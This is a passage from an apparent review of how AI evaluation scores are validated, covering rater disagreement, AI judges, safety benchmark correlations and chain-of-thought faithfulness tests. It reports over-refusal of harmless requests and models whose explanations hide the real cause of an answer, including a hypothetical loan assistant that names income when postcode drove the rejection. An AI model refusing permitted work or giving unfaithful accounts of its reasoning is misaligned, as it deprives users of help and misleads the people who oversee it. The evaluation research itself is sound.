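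Aroyo and colleagues had 123 US raters each assess the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. They aimed for equal numbers of raters across combinations of three age groups and four ethnic groups. They then removed 19 raters for careless work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Most rating projects use three to five people per conversation, which is too few to compare groups.

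The remaining 104 raters called conversations safe just over 60% of the time and unsafe 33% of the time, and were unsure about the rest. *GRASP* tests whether disagreement depends on demographic group by dividing the agreement within a group by its agreement with outsiders. White men had an alpha of 0.218 among themselves and scored 0.173 on the equivalent measure with everyone else, a ratio of 1.26. For White women the ratio was 0.75, so they agreed with outsiders more than with one another. Age and gender made no significant difference by themselves, although gender mattered in combination with ethnicity.

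Randomly shuffling the raters' demographic details rarely reproduced these patterns, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. But they explain only a little of the disagreement. Even Latine women, the group with the most internal agreement, had an alpha of only 0.238. A panel with the right demographic balance would still contain many people who disagree with others in their own group.

Some of this disagreement may also come from the scoring rule. Raters answered 16 safety questions about each conversation, and a single "yes" made the whole conversation unsafe. A rater who mistakenly answered "yes" to 2% of questions would mark about 28% of safe conversations as unsafe. Aroyo and colleagues accept that researchers need better ways to separate sincere differences of opinion from errors and badly designed tasks.

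### When averaging destroys information

The average of several ratings is better than any one rating when raters share a standard and make independent mistakes, but if they hold different standards, the average may not match any rater's view.

Jafari and colleagues found that psychiatrists applied different standards when rating how well an answer set boundaries and stated the AI's limits. The strictest psychiatrist gave a high grade only if the answer reminded users that it came from an AI and not from a professional. Few answers did, so this psychiatrist gave 92% of the answers a 2 out of 5. The most lenient psychiatrist was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Of the 170 answers that the lenient psychiatrist gave a 4, the strict one gave 163 a 2, so averaging their ratings would give those answers a 3, which neither psychiatrist thought was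 right.

The psychiatrists had practiced with the rubric together for 90 minutes, so their disagreement wasn't simply confusion. They disagreed more about answers on suicide, which matter most, than about answers on attention-deficit disorder. Jafari and colleagues conclude that such conflicts are irreducible. With only three raters, though, it is hard to tell whether the conflicts reflect different schools of psychiatry or individual personalities.

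Raters would disagree about whether an AI should always disclose that it is an AI. A benchmark designer could keep that disagreement out of the ratings by asking only whether the answer includes a statement that it comes from an AI, which raters would nearly always agree on. The designer would then have decided openly whether to expect disclosure every time, instead of leaving that to whoever was on the panel.

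An average rating can hide differences in how well an explanation serves different audiences. Suppose auditors give a list of sixty accurate attribution numbers a 5 because it shows how the postcode affects decisions, while an equal number of loan applicants give it a 1 because they can't understand it. Its average is 3, the same as that of a bland paragraph that everyone rates 3. Publishing a score for each audience would preserve the difference between auditors and applicants, and publishing the full distribution of ratings would at least show that raters disagreed.

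### Adding more raters

When the disagreement is mostly random, a benchmark can overcome it by averaging more ratings. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts the reliability of the average of k raters from the reliability r of a single rater:

reliability of the average = k × r / [1 + (k − 1) × r]

If a single rater has a reliability of 0.4, three raters have a combined reliability of 0.67 (1.2 / 1.8), and six have 0.80 (2.4 / 3.0). Each extra rater raises reliability by less than the one before.

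| Reliability of one rater | Three raters | Six raters | Twenty raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| 0.2 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.93 |

A benchmark therefore needs few raters for a reliable average when they agree moderately well, but many when they barely agree. For the psychiatrists' ratings of boundaries, which had an ICC of 0.087, it would need 42 psychiatrists per answer to reach a reliability of 0.80. Liedeker and colleagues collected about 24 sets of ratings per explanation and still got only modest reliability. Even if the average of 24 ratings had a reliability of 0.6, the reliability of a single rating would be only about 0.06.

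The formula assumes that raters are interchangeable and that their errors are independent. A designer with plenty of ratings can check its predictions by splitting the raters into two groups and correlating the groups' averages, as in *SCRIBE* (2026). If half of all psychiatrists hold the strict view of boundaries and half the lenient one, a large panel will produce a stable average of about 3. But that average will depend on which psychiatrists the designer recruited, and it will hide the disagreement.

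Adding raters doesn't improve validity. If a convincing explanation falsely attributes a rejection to income, the average of six people's ratings will be more consistent than one person's rating, but just as wrong about what caused the rejection.

The DICES data include a stable average that experts often disagreed with. If one rater's reliability is about 0.17, which is typical of the alphas in *GRASP*, the average of 104 raters has a reliability of about 0.96. Yet the majority verdict differed from that of trust-and-safety experts on 34% of the conversations. The experts called 30% of the conversations unsafe that the crowd called safe, and for the other 4% it was the reverse. The experts may have noticed dangers that the crowd missed, or they may have followed company rules that the crowd didn't share, and recruiting more crowd raters wouldn't show which.

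### AI judges

Benchmark designers have a reason to replace a human panel with an AI judge, which can score thousands of explanations for less than it costs to hire the panel. The replacement is safe only if the judge's scores match those of suitable people and those people can observe what the benchmark is meant to measure.

In *XAI-Arena*, Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 rate explanations of small prediction models from 1 to 7 on eight qualities, including clarity, transparency and faithfulness. The judge produced more than 17,000 sets of ratings. As a check, 48 online volunteers rated six explanations of a prediction about one telephone customer. For four of these explanations, the average human and AI ratings on the eight qualities (32 pairs) had a correlation of 0.69.

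The overall correlation may overstate agreement because its 32 pairs mix different qualities. If people and the AI both tend to give higher marks for clarity than for transparency, the correlation will be positive even if they disagree about which explanation is clearest. Within single qualities, the correlations ranged from 1.00 for simplicity to −0.89 for how well the explanation helps someone act. These correlations are weak evidence because each is based on only four explanations, and Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues call them exploratory.

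A more serious problem is that the judge may have rated the explanation methods' reputations rather than the faithfulness of their explanations. It didn't run the prediction models, but its prompt named the type of model and the explanation method. The choice of method accounted for about 87% of the variation in its faithfulness ratings, with SHAP, a popular feature-attribution method, ranked first and LIME last. The ratings had almost no correlation (−0.13) with the results of a test that removed the most important inputs. The volunteers couldn't see inside the models either, so they couldn't correct the judge's ratings.

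High agreement with people can also mean little when one answer is very common. For *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts reviewed labels from an AI system and agreed with one another 92.6% of the time and with the system 95.7%. But almost all the labels were in the "correct" class, and kappa between the experts was only 0.067. Such a sample contains too few mistakes to show whether the AI or the experts can find them.

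Lucas and colleagues list three known preferences of AI judges, which tend to favor the answer that comes first, longer answers, and text from their own model family. They cite Zheng and colleagues, who measured the effect of position at 5 to 15 percentage points. A designer can swap the order of the answers and average the results, or pad an explanation with repetition and check whether its score rises. Comparing a judge's scores with people's wouldn't necessarily expose a preference for length, because people also trust long explanations more, as Steyvers and colleagues found.

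Running the same AI judge repeatedly doesn't solve these problems, because it can give an explanation the same wrong score every time. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) compares two AI judges with nine people who rated 300 responses. The people's ratings had an average correlation of 0.97, so disagreement among them is unlikely to explain large gaps between their ratings and the judges'.

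Using several different judges is better, but they may share errors. Suppose two judges each classify 80% of explanations correctly as faithful or unfaithful. If their mistakes are independent, they will agree on 68% of items. If they make exactly the same mistakes, they will agree on 100%, though each is still only 80% accurate. Models trained on similar text could easily accept the same fluent but unfaithful explanations, so a pair of judges with higher agreement may be worse than a pair with lower agreement.

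In *XAI-Arena*, GPT-5.4's and Claude Opus 4.7's ratings of faithfulness had a correlation of 0.71, while Claude's and Mistral Small 4's had a correlation of 0.42. Claude's and Mistral's ratings of how understandable the explanations were overall had no correlation. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues describe the three models' patterns as broadly similar, which overstates their agreement.

Safety benchmark results also depend on the choice of judge. Al Hasan and Biswas measured how often one Llama model complied harmfully, and the rate was 0.11% according to one judge and 1.12% according to the other. The judges differed most over answers that began with a warning and then helped anyway.

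One of the two researchers then reviewed 50 cases of disagreement and sided with the first judge in 47 and the second in 41. A reviewer can agree with only one of two judges who gave different labels, so these numbers should add up to no more than 50. They add up to 88, which means both judges must have matched the reviewer in at least 38 cases. The review may have merged some labels, but as it stands it can't show which judge to trust.

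### RAIL Guard's failure rates

Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026), in *RAIL Guard*, report the most dramatic transparency scores of any suite. They collected 4,276 answers from four models, including GPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to questions about health, finance, law, education, customer support and programming. Automated evaluators scored each answer from 0 to 10 on eight dimensions:

| Dimension | Answers that failed |
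|---|---|
| Safety | 0.9% |
| Fairness | 3.3% |
| Privacy | 3.7% |
| User impact | 15.6% |
| Reliability | 19.9% |
| Inclusivity | 82.5% |
| Accountability | 92.8% |
| Transparency | 93.0% |

Only 10% of the answers fell below the overall pass mark of 7, so an answer could easily fail on transparency and still pass overall. The median overall score was 7.5, so raising the pass mark by half a point would have failed about half of the answers. Without the distribution of transparency scores, a reader can't tell whether the 93% of answers that failed on transparency were far below the pass mark or just under it.

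Verma and colleagues define an answer as transparent if it gives its reasoning, states its limitations and cites its sources. This has little to do with what a developer publishes. It also differs from faithfulness, because the evaluators check whether the answer includes reasoning but don't test whether that reasoning produced it. The bank's assistant could meet all three criteria by telling the applicant that it rejected her because of her income, citing her application form and warning that it sometimes makes mistakes, even if the real reason was her postcode.

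Many good answers would fail, because someone who asks for a short piece of code rarely wants a bibliography, and the models' only standing instruction was to be a helpful assistant. Verma and colleagues call the three worst dimensions "structural" and argue that current models can't cite sources or represent diverse perspectives without changes to their design. They have some evidence, since rewriting answers with specific feedback didn't improve the scores on those dimensions. But a model that answers from memory may have no source it can honestly cite. In that case, the low score reflects the lack of a search tool more than concealment.

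People wrote the questions and checked their difficulty, but nobody compared the transparency scores with human ratings. Verma and colleagues leave that to future work and acknowledge that their evaluators may be biased. They compared two automated methods, a quick one using small classifiers and simple rules and a slower one using an AI judge. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.46, so one set accounts for only about 21% of the variation in the other. Verma and colleagues interpret this to mean that the methods complement each other, but it could equally mean that at least one of them measures the eight dimensions badly.

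They also present the evaluator's confidence as well calibrated without the outside standard of correctness that calibration requires. They compare failure rates, which were 26.2% for answers the evaluator scored with low confidence and 0.56% for answers it scored with high confidence, but the evaluator itself decided which answers failed.

A human check could be small. Three people could each read 200 answers and record whether each one gives reasons, admits a limitation and cites a source. Half the answers should come from the 7% that passed, since a random sample of 200 would contain only about 14 of those. The results would show whether the evaluators had missed things in the text or had graded strictly.

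## Statistical tests of what the scores measure

Researchers can examine whether a score measures transparency by running many models through several tests and comparing the rankings. Two tests meant to measure the same quality should rank the models similarly (convergent validity), and tests of different qualities should rank them less alike (discriminant validity). People can also check whether an automated evaluator has read an answer correctly, but that doesn't show whether its score measures transparency.

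### Comparing rankings

The usual statistic is Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / [n × (n² − 1)]

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's positions in the two rankings. Identical rankings give 1, unrelated ones about 0, and reversed ones −1. Suppose two refusal tests rank the same five models, but the top two swap places on the second test, and so do the bottom two. Each of those four models has moved one place, so ρ = 1 − 24/120, or 0.8.

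Two tests may also agree because they share a method. The psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske therefore proposed in 1959 that researchers measure several qualities, each by several methods. Suppose a designer measures both refusal and the honesty of explanations, once with multiple-choice questions and once with free text that an AI judge scores. Here are two invented sets of correlations:

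| Pair of tests | What they share | Good result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal by multiple choice, refusal by AI judge | Quality | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Honesty by multiple choice, honesty by AI judge | Quality | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| Refusal and honesty, both by multiple choice | Method | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Refusal and honesty, both by AI judge | Method | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| Refusal by multiple choice, honesty by AI judge | Neither | 0.25 | 0.10 |

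If the result is bad, a model's rank depends mostly on how well it handles multiple-choice questions or how highly the judge scores its answers, so neither "refusal" nor "honesty" accurately describes what the tests measure.

Low correlations can also come from noise. If two tests measure the same quality, their expected correlation is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. GovTech's refusal rate has a standard error of about 5 percentage points on 50 prompts. If models' true refusal rates also had a standard deviation of 5 points, half of the variance in the scores would be noise, giving a reliability of 0.5. Two such tests of the same quality would then have an expected correlation of only about 0.5.

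### Fifty-six benchmarks and 53 models

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Meera Desai and colleagues ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by what their designers said they measured. Seventeen covered capabilities (reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarization). The other 39 covered refusal, over-refusal (refusing harmless requests), detecting unsafe content, ethics, privacy, unsafe behavior and bias. The researchers then dropped four benchmarks that barely distinguished between the models and four whose rankings depended on how models formatted their answers.

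These 11 concepts don't include transparency or explainability, and none of the benchmarks scores a model's explanation of its answer. Desai and colleagues' selection rules would have excluded many tests that do, because they ruled out benchmarks that need human scoring or have more than one exchange. A test that asks the bank's assistant for a decision and then for its reasons wouldn't have qualified. Their results can therefore serve as a standard of comparison for transparency tests, but they aren't evidence about those tests.

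Safety benchmarks meant to measure the same concept often correlated weakly with each other. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, many correlations were close to zero or negative. The average correlation between benchmarks for the same concept was 0.29 higher for capability benchmarks than for safety benchmarks. The gap was 0.38 among the 26 models released in or after October 2024, so older, weaker models aren't the cause.

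Capability benchmarks had the opposite problem, since the labels "reasoning" and "knowledge" may describe one general ability. Scores on two reasoning benchmarks agreed no more closely than scores on a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark.

The results depended heavily on the method of measurement. A model's rank on one benchmark's gender-bias questions predicted its rank on that benchmark's race-bias questions much better than it predicted its rank on another benchmark's gender-bias questions, with a difference of 0.72 between the average correlations. Using an AI judge also made benchmarks' results more alike than measuring the same concept did. This resembles the bad result in the invented table, and it matters for explainability because many tests of explanations rely on AI judges.

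Two benchmarks can produce similar rankings for different reasons, so the researchers also looked at answers to single questions on the 37 benchmarks that allowed it. They used a standard model from educational testing:

P(right answer) = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

A model whose ability is one point above a question's difficulty has a 73% chance of getting it right. For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted this formula once with a single ability per model and once with a separate ability for each benchmark. They then predicted answers that they had held back. If both benchmarks measure the same thing, separate abilities should hardly improve the predictions. The table shows the improvement on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1:

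| Pair of benchmarks | Improvement from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and knowledge | 0.011 |
| Two capability benchmarks with the same concept | 0.012 |
| Two safety benchmarks with the same concept | 0.032 |
| Refusal and over-refusal | 0.062 |

The last row shows discriminant validity. Over-refusal benchmarks are meant to catch a fault that refusal benchmarks miss, and the two kinds had an average correlation of −0.42 when both were scored so that higher is better. Models that refuse more harmful requests thus tend to refuse more harmless ones too.

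The safety benchmarks may still be sound even if they agree only weakly. Desai and colleagues compare them to the Apgar score, which adds up five signs of a newborn's health that needn't correlate. Refusing to help with a weapon and refusing to encourage self-harm may likewise be separate behaviors. If so, a benchmark's designer should explain why a single "safety" score includes both, as doctors can for the Apgar score.

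### Safety scores that follow capability

Richard Ren and colleagues reported in 2024 that models' rankings on many safety benchmarks closely followed a general capability score. They called their paper *Safetywashing* because a developer could present an ordinary capability gain as progress on safety.

The newer data support a weaker version of this. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with benchmarks of other safety concepts, but by only 0.04 on average. The direction also varied. WMDP, for example, treats knowledge that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons as a danger, so a model that knows more science can score as less safe.

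BBQ, a common test of social bias, is the clearest single case. One of its questions reads, "Maria and John often go to the gym together. Who is strong?" The right answer is that the passage doesn't contain enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by an average of 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23).

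Developers rely on BBQ to measure bias. Desai and colleagues checked 11 recent model releases and found that three reported BBQ accuracy, and none of those three used more than one other bias test. HELM Safety also includes BBQ. A buyer who sees BBQ accuracy rise between two versions of a model may be seeing better reasoning rather than less bias.

However, this comparison may somewhat understate how well BBQ measures bias. Other bias benchmarks often give conflicting results, so even a perfect bias test might correlate weakly with them. BBQ also has a separate bias score, which developers report less often. The result is good evidence that BBQ's accuracy score depends on reasoning, but weaker evidence that it doesn't measure bias at all.

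A fairness test in DecodingTrust has a similar fault. It gives a model details about a person, such as race, gender and education, has it predict whether that person earns more than $50,000, and compares the predictions across groups. A model that reflects real inequality more accurately may produce a larger gap between groups and get a worse fairness score.

Designers could catch such problems before publishing, but as Bean and colleagues found, many offer no evidence of validity at all.

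### Attribution methods that disagree

Measures of explanations should be tested in the same way. Feature attribution is a good place to start because several methods can explain the same prediction. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used these methods at work, and 21 said they had often seen the methods disagree. One had seen a bankruptcy count toward a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

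To measure how much explanations agree, the researchers applied six explanation methods to models trained on criminal-risk scores, loan applications, news articles and photographs. One of their statistics, feature agreement, is the share of top features that two explanations have in common. If one lists postcode, income and debt, in that order, and the other lists income, age and debt, feature agreement is 2/3. Rank agreement counts only the shared features that are in the same position. In this example only debt is, so rank agreement is 1/3.

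Some of the agreement they found would be expected by chance. The researchers compared the top five of the seven features in the criminal-risk data. Two random lists of five from seven features would share 71% of their entries on average, and always at least three. The order of the features is more informative. For a neural network trained on these data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants. For the news articles, rank agreement on the top 11 words was mostly below 0.1.

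The size of the features also mattered. LIME and KernelSHAP, which ranked patches of a photograph, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while two methods that ranked individual pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

The disagreement matters more because users often don't know how to resolve it. Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of conflicting explanations to another group of researchers and practitioners. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favorite method, or didn't know what to do.

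But two attribution methods can disagree without either being wrong, because every attribution compares the input with a reference point, and the two methods may use different ones. Suppose the loan applicant earns $2,400 a month. Her income helps her application compared with someone who earns nothing, but hurts it compared with the average applicant, who earns $3,500. A method that uses the first comparison will give her income a positive score, and a method that uses the second will give it a negative score. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) therefore advises users to check that two methods share a reference point, and several other settings, before drawing conclusions from a disagreement. It also cites a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that no attribution method can satisfy a short list of desirable properties all at once, so some disagreement will remain even as methods improve.

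### Faithfulness tests on the same models

A user faced with conflicting explanations could pick the most faithful one, but the tests of faithfulness disagree too.

The same test can give different results depending on how it is scored. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) collected 10,276 cases from 12 open-weight models in which a hint had changed the model's answer. A search for phrases such as "the professor suggested" counted 74.4% of the chains of thought as acknowledging the hint. Adding a panel of three AI judges for the cases the search missed raised this to 82.6%. When Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the chain of thought treated the hint as a reason for the answer, rather than just mentioning it, the figure was 69.7%.

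The gap between the panel method and Claude varied widely by type of hint. Sycophancy hints offer an opinion that the model may want to agree with, metadata hints hide the answer in data attached to the question, and grader hints come from material used to mark answers:

| Type of hint | Admitted, according to panel method | Admitted, according to Claude | Only the panel method said yes | Only Claude said yes | Kappa |
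|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 97.3% | 53.9% | 883 | 2 | 0.06 |
| Metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% | 151 | 297 | 0.36 |
| Grader | 80.6% | 77.7% | 313 | 230 | 0.42 |

For sycophancy hints, nearly all the disagreement runs in one direction. The models often mentioned the opinion, but Claude often judged that the mention didn't amount to admitting its influence, so the two methods measured different things. For grader hints, the disagreements run in both directions. The overall rates are close only because 313 disagreements one way nearly cancel 230 the other way, and the methods gave different verdicts on 19% of these cases. Young therefore understates the importance of the method in concluding that it barely matters for these hints.

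The choice of scoring method also affected the rankings. One Qwen model ranked first under the panel method and seventh under Claude's scoring. Across all 12 models, the rank correlation between the two methods was 0.67. Many safety benchmarks that measure the same concept agree less than that, but they use different questions, while these two methods scored the same text.

Tests that work in different ways agree less. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) applied two other tests to chains of thought that had failed a hint test. One replaces the reasoning with dots, and the other makes the model unlearn a step. For the smallest Llama model they tested, at least half of the chains eligible for the unlearning test passed it. They argue that these chains are incomplete, not false. When they let another model, Gemma, answer up to 16 times, the chance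 that at least one chain mentioned a professor's hint rose to nearly 90%.

That last figure offers limited reassurance because the bank sends the applicant only one explanation. A model that mentions the hint in just 13% of independent attempts has about a 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16. More attempts also hardly helped when the hint came from metadata or visual markers.

Other comparisons point the same way:

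- In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026), two faithfulness tests gave opposite verdicts on 48% of explanations for a set of common-sense questions. Two coins would disagree 50% of the time.
- *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) introduces a test whose results had a correlation of only about 0.10 with tests that edit the text and 0.25 with the unlearning test. This was a small check on one model and one set of questions.
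- *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) reports correlations of at least 0.67 among three measures. But these are three ways of calculating how far an answer shifts after the same edit, so they ought to agree.

Shared methods produce agreement among explainability measures, as they do among safety benchmarks. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) found that measures that gradually alter an image's pixels tended to rank attribution methods similarly to one another, and so did measures that correlate attribution values with the model's output. A designer who picks three measures from one of these families will find that they correlate strongly, but this is weak evidence that they are valid.

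Correlations on a fixed set of explanations can't show what happens when developers train for a high score. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, trained three small models to do better on one test and then gave them the others. Training on one text-editing test improved results on another in 96 of 144 comparisons (67%). If the tests had nothing in common, about half would have improved by chance. Training on the unlearning test improved results on the other tests in 47 of 55 comparisons. The tests therefore have something in common, but a developer could still raise one score without raising the rest.

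### Error or different qualities

Two tests of faithfulness may disagree because at least one is wrong, or because they measure different things under the same name. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue that much of the disagreement is of the second kind. Defining a faithful explanation as one that "accurately reflects the model's behavior" leaves a tester to choose which altered inputs to compare with the original, what response counts in the explanation's favor, and how to combine the results. Shanklin et al. prove that common measures, including comprehensiveness and sufficiency, can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

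The loan assistant shows how. Suppose it rejects an application with 90% probability. The applicant's postcode is damaging by itself, while a missed payment matters mainly in combination with her large debts. One explanation names the postcode and the other names the missed payment:

| Explanation | Rejection without this fact | Rejection with only this fact | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
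|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Missed payment | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

The missed payment scores better on comprehensiveness and the postcode scores better on sufficiency, and neither result is wrong. An applicant who wants to know which single fact hurt her most, given everything else in her file, needs the comprehensiveness result. An investigator who suspects discrimination may care more that the postcode is nearly enough by itself to produce the decision.

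Shanklin and colleagues want testers to justify their choices based on the setting. For example, US lenders must tell rejected applicants the "principal reasons" for the decision. The researchers examined a US bank's proposed method for selecting those reasons and found that the legal setting supports some of the method's choices but does not settle others.

This defense can excuse too much, because the designer of any failed test can say afterward that it measured something else. Designers should therefore state what a test measures before they see the results. Some disagreements are plainly errors. A method is unstable if it gives a different ranking each time someone runs it with the same settings, and a test is wrong if it misses an answer that researchers already know.

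*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) compares its measures with outside evidence about which of two models was more faithful. One measure ranked the models in the wrong order. For the measures that ranked them correctly, the result is only modest evidence that they track faithfulness, because a random guess would be right half the time.

### Trade-offs between qualities

If transparency and explainability are separate from safety and fairness, improving one may leave the others unchanged or make them worse. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Intersectionality* (Cresswell, 2025) examines every pair of five qualities, including explainability, and describes how work on one can harm the other.

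The most relevant experiment comes from Kemmerzell and Schreiner (2024), in *Quantifying the Trade-Offs Between Dimensions of Trustworthy AI*. They trained image classifiers on four sets of photographs to label people's gender, changed the training in several ways, and measured the effects:

| Change to training | What improved | What got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Local Gradient Alignment, a method for more stable attributions | Explainability, robustness | Fairness, privacy, accuracy |
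| Training for fairness | Fairness, but only in the most biased models | Explainability, robustness, and fairness in the other models |
| Differential privacy, which adds noise to hide individuals' data | Privacy | Explainability, fairness, accuracy |
| Data augmentation, which adds more varied images | Robustness, explainability, accuracy | Privacy and fairness, slightly |

Stanford HAI reports that differential privacy reduced accuracy by up to 33 percentage points in some configurations. It concludes from this and two other studies that improving one quality tends to worsen another. That is a fair reading of the first three rows, but data augmentation improved three things with little downside.

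Cecchini and colleagues (2024) scored 11 language models and found that GPT-4 scored highest on robustness while Llama 2 7B was best at avoiding toxic text. The two scores therefore rank models differently, as discriminant validity requires. The study didn't test trade-offs directly, and because the models differ in many other ways, its results don't show that making GPT-4 less toxic would make it less robust.

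Kemmerzell and Schreiner changed the training themselves, so their evidence about cause and effect is much better, but it may not carry over to language models. Their classifiers chose a gender label for a photograph, and explaining such a choice means showing which parts of the image mattered. A language model writes its own explanation, and developers can train that text directly. Developers also usually add refusals late in training, with methods quite unlike those in the table. A similar trade-off may appear in Matton and colleagues' experiment, where safety training seemed to make models avoid naming a culprit without revealing why. A proper test would train copies of one language model with and without the safety step, then compare the faithfulness of their explanations.

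If such a trade-off exists, there is more reason to measure explanations. Otherwise, a developer could raise a model's refusal rate while making its explanations less honest, and readers could not tell from the published scores.

### Holding every score to the same standard

Guldimann and colleagues left explainability unscored in COMPL-AI because they found no rigorous way to measure it. The evidence on faithfulness tests suggests that their concern was reasonable. But benchmarks already include bias tests that disagree with one another, and scores on one popular bias test track reasoning ability. If poor measurement justifies leaving out explainability, it also justifies leaving out much of what benchmarks now report as fairness.

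This argument rules out a double standard, but it can't show that any explainability test is good. A designer could accept it and remove the bias tests. Adding another doubtful score would give buyers one more number they could misread.

Some existing scores are also weaker than others. AI judges agree closely on refusals, and refusal and over-refusal behave like distinct qualities, as their names imply. "Explainability" as a general label has no comparable support, but some narrower measures have more. For example, planting a hint gives the tester a known cause to look for in the model's explanation, and the name "share of planted hints admitted" implies little beyond what the score measures.

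The evidence on faithfulness tests also covers fewer models than the evidence on safety benchmarks. Safety benchmarks were compared across 53 models and failed parts of that comparison. The comparisons of faithfulness tests described here cover at most 12 models, and most cover four or fewer. It is therefore too early to say whether explanation tests are better or worse than bias tests.

Applying the same standard to all scores, old and new, would require evidence that each one measures what it is named for. BBQ accuracy would need a warning about the role of reasoning, and a broad transparency score from an AI judge could not be adopted until someone had validated it. Several narrow tests of explanations could meet the standard sooner.

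### How to test a new transparency score

Suppose a designer proposes a score for how often a model admits that planted hints influenced its answers. Desai and colleagues have published their models' answers and scores, so the designer could run the new test on the same models and compare it with 48 benchmarks with relatively little work. The models would have to generate new explanations, because the original study limited multiple-choice answers to five tokens. The designer should also add current models.

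The designer should write down what would count as success or failure before running anything:

| Compare the new score with | Expected if the score is valid | A warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| The same test with fresh hints | Nearly the same ranking | A different ranking |
| A test that changes facts in the question instead of planting hints | A clear positive correlation | A correlation near zero |
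| General capability | A lower correlation than in the row above | A higher one |
| Length of explanations | A weak correlation | Wordier models score better |
| Other tests that use the same AI judge | A weak correlation | A strong one, whatever they measure |

Capability needs special care, because better models may do well on everything. A partial correlation removes its effect:

r(A, B without C) = (r_AB − r_AC × r_BC) / √[(1 − r_AC²) × (1 − r_BC²)]

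Suppose the hint test (A) and the changed-fact test (B) have a correlation of 0.60, and each has a correlation of 0.70 with capability (C). The partial correlation between A and B, controlling for C, is (0.60 − 0.49) / 0.51, or about 0.22, so most of the agreement between the two tests came from general ability.

The precision of a correlation also depends on the number of models. With 12 models, a correlation of 0.67 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.16 to 0.90, so the true correlation could be weak or very strong. With 53 models, the interval narrows to about 0.49 to 0.80, but the true uncertainty is larger because models from the same family aren't independent.

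Correlations alone can't show that the score measures transparency, since all the tests might share a fault. The designer should also test models whose reasons for a decision are already known. For example, one could train an open-weight model to reject applicants because of their postcode but give income as the reason, and a second copy to reject the same applicants and give the postcode as the reason. A valid score must put the second copy well above the first. Auditors could also read both models' explanations and try to identify the rejections that the postcode caused. If they do no better with the higher-scoring model's explanations, the score isn't measuring transparency in a sense that an applicant or regulator would care about.

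Scoring should cost much less than training the models with known answers and paying the auditors. Young paid $48.99 for Claude to judge all 10,276 cases.

A score for developers' disclosures needs a different study, because there are too few developers for these statistics to work. The latest Foundation Model Transparency Index covers 13. If its scores correlated at 0.50 with those of another index, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.07 to 0.82. Two indexes may also disagree because one measures openness and the other transparency. Anthropic scores higher than Meta on the Transparency Index, but its Claude 4.5 Haiku ranks below Meta's Llama 4 Maverick in the Openness Index results that Stanford HAI reports. Auditors could better validate a disclosure score by checking a sample of the disclosures that earned points against the companies' own records.
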